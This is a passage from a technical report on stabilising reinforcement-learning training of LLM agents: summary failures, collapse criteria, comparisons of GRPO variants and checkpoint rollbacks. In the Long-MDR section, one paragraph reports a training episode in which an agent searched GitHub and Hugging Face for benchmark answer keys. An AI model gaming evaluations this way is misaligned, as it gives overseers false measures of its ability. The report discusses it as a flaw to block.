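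The paper relates this to the Echo Trap but gives no reward-spread figures for the collapsed run, so the connection is plausible but unproven.

Sharing a prefix can't be harmful under all conditions, because every later turn of an ordinary episode shares a prefix with the earlier ones. The two studies also train on different things:

| | *CUA-GYM* | *Qwen-AgentWorld* |
|---|---|---|
| What the model writes | An agent's actions | The environment's replies |
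| Samples from one trajectory | Parts of one attempt | Separate prediction tasks |
| Reward | One result for the whole episode | A separate score for each prediction |
| Source of the history | The current or a recent policy | Stored trajectories |

In *CUA-GYM*, the slices are terms of one sum, as in the formula at the start of this section. Each batch still contains 128 different tasks with sixteen attempts at each, however many slices those attempts produce. In the world-model runs, expanding every trajectory could fill a batch with near-duplicates, because its 128 prompts might come from only ten trajectories.

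Near-duplicates carry less information than their number suggests. If $n$ samples have a pairwise correlation of $r$, averaging them reduces noise only as much as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent samples would. Thirteen samples with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.9. The update therefore depends heavily on a few trajectories, and the model can keep reinforcing whatever happens to score well on them.

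Both studies used GSPO, which computes one importance ratio per sequence, so the choice of algorithm doesn't explain the difference. Wang, Lu and colleagues showed that training can succeed with sliced episodes. In runs planned for 1,000 steps, they raised a 35-billion-parameter model's score on OSWorld-Verified, a set of computer tasks, from 54.5% to 62.1%.

I don't think the results conflict. The world-model result is evidence against filling a batch with many separate prompts from a few trajectories, and it would apply to slicing if the trainer kept the number of slices fixed and let the number of tasks shrink. To isolate the cause, one could train the world model on every turn but spread the turns of each trajectory across distant batches. If that run stayed stable, the problem would be too many turns from the same trajectory in one batch, but if it still collapsed, repeated exposure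 to the same histories would be a better explanation.

### When the summaries fail

Compaction can also fail while training appears to run normally. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a Linux terminal, in episodes that could last 300 turns or more. In one set of runs, the context budget didn't match the requested length of the summary, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed, so the software used a short fragment of the history instead.

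The software can easily request a summary too late for it to fit in the window. If the window holds 64,000 tokens and the software asks for a summary of up to 4,000 when 62,000 are already used, only 2,000 remain, so a full-length summary can't fit. With a 4K window, SUPO's 95% threshold may leave only about 200 tokens for the instruction and the summary together, unless the software allows extra room.

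In the *T1* runs, agents that had lost their history repeated finished work. The average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more episodes hit the time limit. The runs still produced episodes and rewards, so no crash revealed the fault. Training can partly adapt a policy to lost history, for example by teaching it to check the state of its files more often, but a larger summary budget would solve the problem without using up training.

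The damage can also affect which episodes reach the trainer. To avoid waiting for slow episodes, Yang and colleagues started more attempts than they needed, kept the first ones to finish and cancelled the rest. In one step, they cancelled 48 of 561 attempts. An agent that repeats its work takes longer, so its episodes are more likely to be cancelled. The remaining batch contains fewer of the long tasks for which compaction matters most.

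### Why a rising turn count is ambiguous

Yang and colleagues list three reasons the number of turns can increase: the agent is doing more useful work, the reward encourages repetition, or the agent has forgotten what it did. This report includes cases of all three.

| Case | Average turns or tool calls | What else happened | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPO on SWE-bench Verified | 27.8 with GRPO, 74.9 with SUPO | Success was 7 points higher | More room for useful work |
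| SUPO in the *ECHO* comparison | Rose during training | *ECHO* scored higher with fewer turns | Useful work mixed with redundant searches |
| *T1* with failed summaries | Rose from 22 to 30 | More episodes reached the time limit | Lost history |
| The EvoTrainer bug-fixing run described earlier | Rose from about 36 to 76 | Training reward fell while the test score rose | Probably repetition that the reward didn't discourage |

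A length penalty is appropriate for only some of these causes of a rising turn count. With SUPO, it could suppress the extra searching that improved the score. With *T1*, it would penalise agents for redoing work they couldn't remember, and might teach them to stop before finishing.

To test whether lost memory is causing the extra turns, the trainer can run one checkpoint with and without compaction on a set of tasks whose full histories fit in the window. If the agent takes fewer turns with its full history, compaction is the cause. If the count stays high, the policy has learned to take more turns, and reading some episodes should show whether the extra ones are useful.

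### Checks for a run that uses compaction

When measuring the summary success rate, the software should count a summary as successful only if the model finished it, it fit in the budget, and the next context contained it. It should count falling back on a fragment as a failure, even if the episode continues. A few dozen test episodes before training would have been enough to reveal the 98.3% failure rate.

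A well-formed summary can still omit information the agent needs. One way to test this is to put a known fact, such as a file path or a test result, in an early tool reply and check whether the agent can state it after each compaction. Lu and colleagues also log the share of episodes that contain a summary and those episodes' success rate. If both fall, the agent may be learning to avoid summaries. Harder tasks take longer and need more summaries, so a lower success rate in summarised episodes doesn't by itself indicate a fault.

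**Repeated actions after compaction.** The log should include the number of tool calls that repeat a call from before the compaction and get the same result. The repeat rate should be compared with that of the same model with its full history, because the *DeLoop* tests showed that some models loop even then. Repeats concentrated in the first few turns after each compaction suggest that missing information is the cause, while repeats spread evenly across the episode suggest that the policy is.

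For each response, the trainer should compare the token IDs saved at sampling with those in the context it is about to use, to check that the sampled and trained contexts match. In *T1*, the agent software converted each response to text and back to tokens at every turn, which could change the tokens. Some chat templates also delete earlier reasoning when a new user message arrives, which shortens the context even when compaction is off.

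Yang and colleagues trained on the exact tokens the model had sampled, but for 2.6% of tokens in the run they audited, the trainer used a slightly different history from the one the model had read. Researchers should therefore report both the share of trained tokens that match the sampled ones and the share whose whole context matches what the model read. They should break down the second figure by the number of compactions so far, because an average over mostly short episodes can hide a fault that appears only after the third compaction.

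## Testing a stabilising method and rescuing a collapsed run

One healthy run is weak evidence that a method prevents collapse, and so is a high best score.

### What the best score hides

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports both the best and the final scores of runs that collapsed. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve maths problems with shorter reasoning, using different rewards for brevity. The task was single-turn, but the final score can also fall below the best in agent training. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

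| Training method | Best score | Score at step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO-LEAD | 88.8% (step 200) | 55.8% |
| ReCut | 87.6% (step 400) | 65.6% |
| GRPO with a length penalty | 86.8% (step 400) | 68.0% |
| ACOER | 88.4% (step 1,200) | 88.4% |

GRPO-LEAD reaches a slightly higher best score than ACOER, the method Lee and colleagues propose, but finishes training almost 33 points behind it.

For their SimpleTIR ablations, Xue and colleagues report each run's highest score within 1,000 gradient steps, but their plots of those runs stop at step 320. Peak scores favour the unstable alternatives, so using them doesn't weaken the case for the filter, but the paper doesn't show how far the alternatives had fallen by step 1,000. The main comparison in *RAGEN-2* also uses peak scores, so its 16-point gain for PPO on Sokoban could be lasting or come from a few good checkpoints.

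Reporting the best of many checkpoints also overstates performance, because the highest score is partly luck. Suppose a policy's true success rate stays at 50% and each test uses 256 new tasks. Each score has a standard error of 3.1 points, so the best of 20 tests will average about 56%, and the best of five about 54%. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the checkpoint on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another. They can also report the score of the last checkpoint.

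The choice should depend on completed tasks rather than training loss. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) found that, in world models, validation loss kept improving while performance collapsed. These were not language models, but the result is a good reason to distrust any measure that doesn't require the agent to act.

### Seeds, budgets and run length

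Showing that a method is stable requires measuring how often its runs collapse, which takes many runs. If a method collapses in 30% of runs, there is still a 34% chance that three runs with different seeds will all avoid collapse. Even if none of ten runs collapses, the true collapse rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. In one setting that Lee and colleagues tested, one seed ended at 84.4% and another at 59.6%.

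Three seeds are more useful for comparing scores. *DAGent* (2026) trained research agents with three seeds per method, and no seed reversed its method's lead over GRPO. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) reports the gain for each seed, which ranges from 4.7 to 6.8 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and from 8.6 to 11.9 points with a 14-billion-parameter model. It tests each trained model once, so the spread between seeds reflects both differences in training and noise in testing.

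Final scores can also hide slow learning. In *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), the proposed method raised final success on WebShop with both seeds. But average success over the whole run was 29.2% with the method and 30.3% without it, so the method must have been behind for part of the run.

A fair comparison also gives every method the same number of episodes, counting any it discards. *RAGEN-2* used 128 episodes per step in every setting when it compared ways of dividing a batch. Dynamic sampling, by contrast, draws extra episodes whenever all the episodes in a group receive the same reward. Every method also has to be tested with the same turn limit. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* found that trained agents lose their advantage over the base model, and sometimes fall behind it, as the limit decreases.

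Baselines need tuning on the same setup as the new method. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) retrained its main baseline, GiGPO, with the latest official code for its additional analyses. It reports results for another baseline, ProxMO, without any spread across seeds, so readers can't tell whether a small difference from ProxMO is real.

Finally, the run has to continue well past the step at which the baseline collapses. In the search experiments by Wu, Xie and colleagues, the void-turn filter delayed the collapse of a 7-billion-parameter model only from step 58 to step 65. If the test had ended at step 60, the filter would have seemed to prevent collapse. A reasonable minimum is twice the number of steps the baseline takes to collapse.

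### A criterion fixed in advance

Researchers who define collapse after seeing the curves can choose a definition that favours their method. Lee and colleagues counted a run as collapsed if it met two conditions:

- Its average reasoning length fell below a set threshold, such as 500 tokens on MATH-500.
- Its accuracy stayed at least 5% below its peak for 200 consecutive steps.

The second condition prevents a single bad test from counting as a collapse. But checkpoints were tested only every 200 steps, so two low scores in a row could be enough to meet it. The tables list total tokens instead of reasoning tokens, so readers cannot check the first condition.

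For agents, the definition of collapse should be based on success on held-out tasks rather than length, because some collapsing agents stop after one turn and others continue aimlessly for twice as many turns as before. Turn counts, entropy and malformed calls can then help identify the kind of collapse.

The margin should also exceed the noise in the test. A 5% fall from a peak of 50% is 2.5 percentage points, while the difference between two checkpoints tested on 256 tasks has a standard error of about 4.4 points. Many agent runs are shorter than 200 steps, so it makes more sense to count evaluations than steps.

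A workable rule is to call a run collapsed when its success rate on a fixed set of 500 tasks stays at least 10 percentage points below its best three-checkpoint average for three evaluations in a row. Applying the same rule to the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in eight attempts would also detect a loss of useful variety in its attempts.

### Which gains survive on one testbed

In *ARLArena*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ten variants of GRPO in one framework. For ALFWorld and WebShop, they started from Qwen3 models fine-tuned on high-scoring episodes, then added penalties for bad formatting and for drifting from the reference model. They also tuned each variant's own settings.

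This preparation mattered as much as the choice of algorithm. On ALFWorld, the fine-tuning added 20.7 points to GRPO's success rate, the format penalty added 7.3 and the KL penalty added 18.1. For the variant with dynamic sampling, raising the sampling limit from two tries to three added 22.2 points. Most of the gains that papers report for new methods could therefore come from comparing them with an untuned baseline.

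The table gives GRPO's success rate, then each variant's difference from it in percentage points.

| Variant | ALFWorld, 4B | WebShop, 4B | ALFWorld, 8B | WebShop, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.4% | 57.7% | 50.9% | 74.0% |
| SAMPO | +30.4 | +20.0 | +46.8 | +10.0 |
| GSPO | +16.3 | +14.8 | +28.8 | +9.2 |
| GiGPO | +18.7 | −1.2 | +29.1 | +4.9 |
| GiGPO with dynamic sampling | −1.8 | +19.1 | +9.4 | +8.4 |
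| EMPG | −4.5 | +6.6 | +20.6 | +1.5 |
| Loss averaged within each response first | +10.3 | −6.4 | −1.6 | +9.6 |
| GRPO with dynamic sampling | −12.8 | −11.5 | −12.8 | +2.5 |
| CISPO | −7.9 | −3.0 | −20.1 | −0.2 |
| Soft clipping | −37.2 | −5.6 | −49.0 | +0.5 |

Only GSPO and SAMPO beat GRPO in all four columns. GSPO clips a whole response at once, using the geometric mean of its token ratios. SAMPO, the paper's proposed method, combines this clip with GiGPO's advantages and dynamic sampling. On Sokoban, SAMPO also beat GRPO (88.9% against 83.9%), but GSPO scored slightly lower than GRPO (82.2%).

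Other gains depend on the task or the model. Averaging the loss within each response helped the smaller model on ALFWorld and hurt it on WebShop, while the larger model showed the reverse. Dynamic sampling improved GRPO's maths scores but usually lowered its scores on the other tasks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because dynamic sampling removes groups in which every attempt fails, and the model would still have learned something from the format penalty in those groups.

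CISPO and soft clipping both loosen PPO's limit on updates to individual tokens. On ALFWorld, they learned fastest at first but collapsed around step 130, so a comparison that stopped at step 100 would have favoured them. The collapse coincided with a growing number of failed responses whose probability had already fallen. Both methods keep lowering the probability of tokens in these responses after PPO's clip would have stopped.

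Masking those responses raised success from 54.4% to 78.9% with CISPO and from 25.2% to 76.9% with soft clipping. A stronger KL penalty raised success to 48.1% with soft clipping but lowered it to 38.5% with CISPO, so a remedy that works for one algorithm needs retesting before use with another.

The comparison has weaknesses. The tables give no spread across seeds, and they list SAMPO's WebShop success with the smaller model as both 77.7% and 74.1%. The lower figure would put SAMPO behind GiGPO with dynamic sampling. Variants with dynamic sampling, including SAMPO, may also have used more episodes per update. Tuning stopped when success varied little over the last fifth of training, but a run stuck near zero would also meet that criterion.

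### Rolling back: the Long-MDR rescue

Once a run has collapsed, the trainer can return to an earlier checkpoint and continue with different settings. *Long-MDR*, released in October 2026, did this with a 9-billion-parameter research agent that works with text and images. Its trigger automates the rule described earlier, which is to watch for falling entropy with a flat reward. The trigger averages entropy and answer score over a window of updates and compares each average with that of the previous window. It fires if, for several checks in a row, entropy has fallen by at least one set threshold and the score has changed by no more than another. The score excludes bonuses and penalties for behaviour, which could change even if the answers were no better. The paper doesn't give the window length or the thresholds, so anyone who copies the trigger has to set them from earlier runs.

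The rescue then took three steps:

1. It restored the policy and the optimiser from step 20, before the collapse.
2. It raised the entropy bonus to 0.005.
3. It lowered the learning rate from 0.000002 to 0.0000015.

Restoring the optimiser state matters because AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients. With a common setting, its average of squared gradients keeps 90% of a spike's contribution after 100 updates. If a run restarted from old weights with the newer averages, its updates would therefore be abnormally small for a long time.

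In the resumed run, entropy eventually recovered, KL divergence grew more slowly, and validation scores were higher than in the original continuation. At step 25, the agent scored 42.3% on BrowseComp-V³, a set of visual browsing questions, with a limit of 75 tool turns. The reported score with a limit of 50 turns is 35.7%, so any comparison of the two runs should use the same limit for both.

This is a single rescue, followed for five steps, with no control run that only rolled back. The improvement could therefore come from the entropy bonus, the lower learning rate or a luckier set of episodes. The step count also excludes steps on the abandoned branch. Sampling alone took about 25 minutes per step, so five abandoned steps would add about two hours.

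Higher validation scores don't always mean better research, either. In one training episode printed in the paper, the agent searched for the benchmark by name and opened GitHub and Hugging Face pages to look for the question and its answer. The formal evaluation blocked such pages. Validation during training needs the same block, because a more exploratory policy might find more answer keys.

### When a restart repeats the failure

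Restarting with the same settings can help if the collapse was partly due to chance. In the world-model study, five of eight seeds collapsed with identical code, and one seed collapsed on one type of graphics card but not on another.

If a run's settings caused its collapse, restarting it with the same settings only delays the next one. When Lee and colleagues penalised the length of wrong answers, training collapsed at all three penalty strengths they tried, including one thirty times weaker than the bonus for short correct answers. Without the penalty, one of the two seeds collapsed. A new seed might therefore rescue a run without the penalty, but a run with it needs a different reward.

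*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* argues that collapse in search agents isn't purely random, because reward often declines before the final failure. One bad update could start such a decline, so the decline alone doesn't prove the claim. The collapse of all four Qwen models is better evidence for it.

The checkpoint may also have been saved after the damage began. In the run that Deng, Li and colleagues plotted, the probability of correct responses was already falling about sixty steps before the reward fell. The checkpoint with the highest reward would therefore have contained a damaged policy. Restarting from a checkpoint saved before the earliest warning sign is safer.

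The best control is a second restart from the same checkpoint with nothing changed except the random seed. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) used a similar design with PPO agents that were not language models. It took 23 good checkpoints, caused collapses by randomly flipping the sign of advantages, and compared how methods recovered from the same starting point. Flipping signs with probability $p$ multiplies the average advantage by $1-2p$, so the size of the disturbance is known. Natural collapses may respond differently to these methods, but comparing methods from shared starting points is worth copying.

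### A worked diagnosis

The values below are invented and describe a search agent trained with GRPO while sampling and updating run at the same time. Lag is the number of updates since sampling. A token's ratio is its current probability divided by its saved sampling probability, and it is extreme if it is below 0.5 or above 2.

| Logged value | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 | Step 100 | Step 120 |
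|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out success | 41% | 45% | 46% | 42% | 29% |
| Average lag | 2 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Extreme ratios, all episodes | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 4.5% | 9.0% |
| Extreme ratios, episodes with no lag | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Gradient norm before clipping | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 19 |
| Entropy | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Malformed calls | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 14% |
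| Average turns | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 15 |

Stale episodes are the cause to test first because the lag jumped between steps 60 and 80, before success fell. Extreme ratios became common only in episodes with a lag, so a mismatch between the sampling and training software is unlikely to be the main problem. Entropy and malformed calls changed later, so they are poor targets for a first remedy. Step 80 has the best score, but the ratios had already started to spread by then.

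The trainer should restore the policy and optimiser from step 60, limit the lag to two updates, and leave every other setting unchanged. It should pause updates while slow agents finish, because discarding late episodes instead would remove many long tasks, changing the mix of training tasks as well as the lag.

The trainer should also restart from step 60 with the original lag. Each version should use three seeds and run to at least step 180. If the runs with limited lag stay healthy and those with the original lag collapse, staleness is the likely cause. If both versions survive, the first collapse may have been bad luck or a temporary fault. If both collapse, the trainer should next check whether the model is assigning less and less probability to saved successful episodes.

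Lowering the learning rate would be a less informative test. It could delay a collapse from almost any cause, so a more stable run wouldn't show that stale episodes were the problem.
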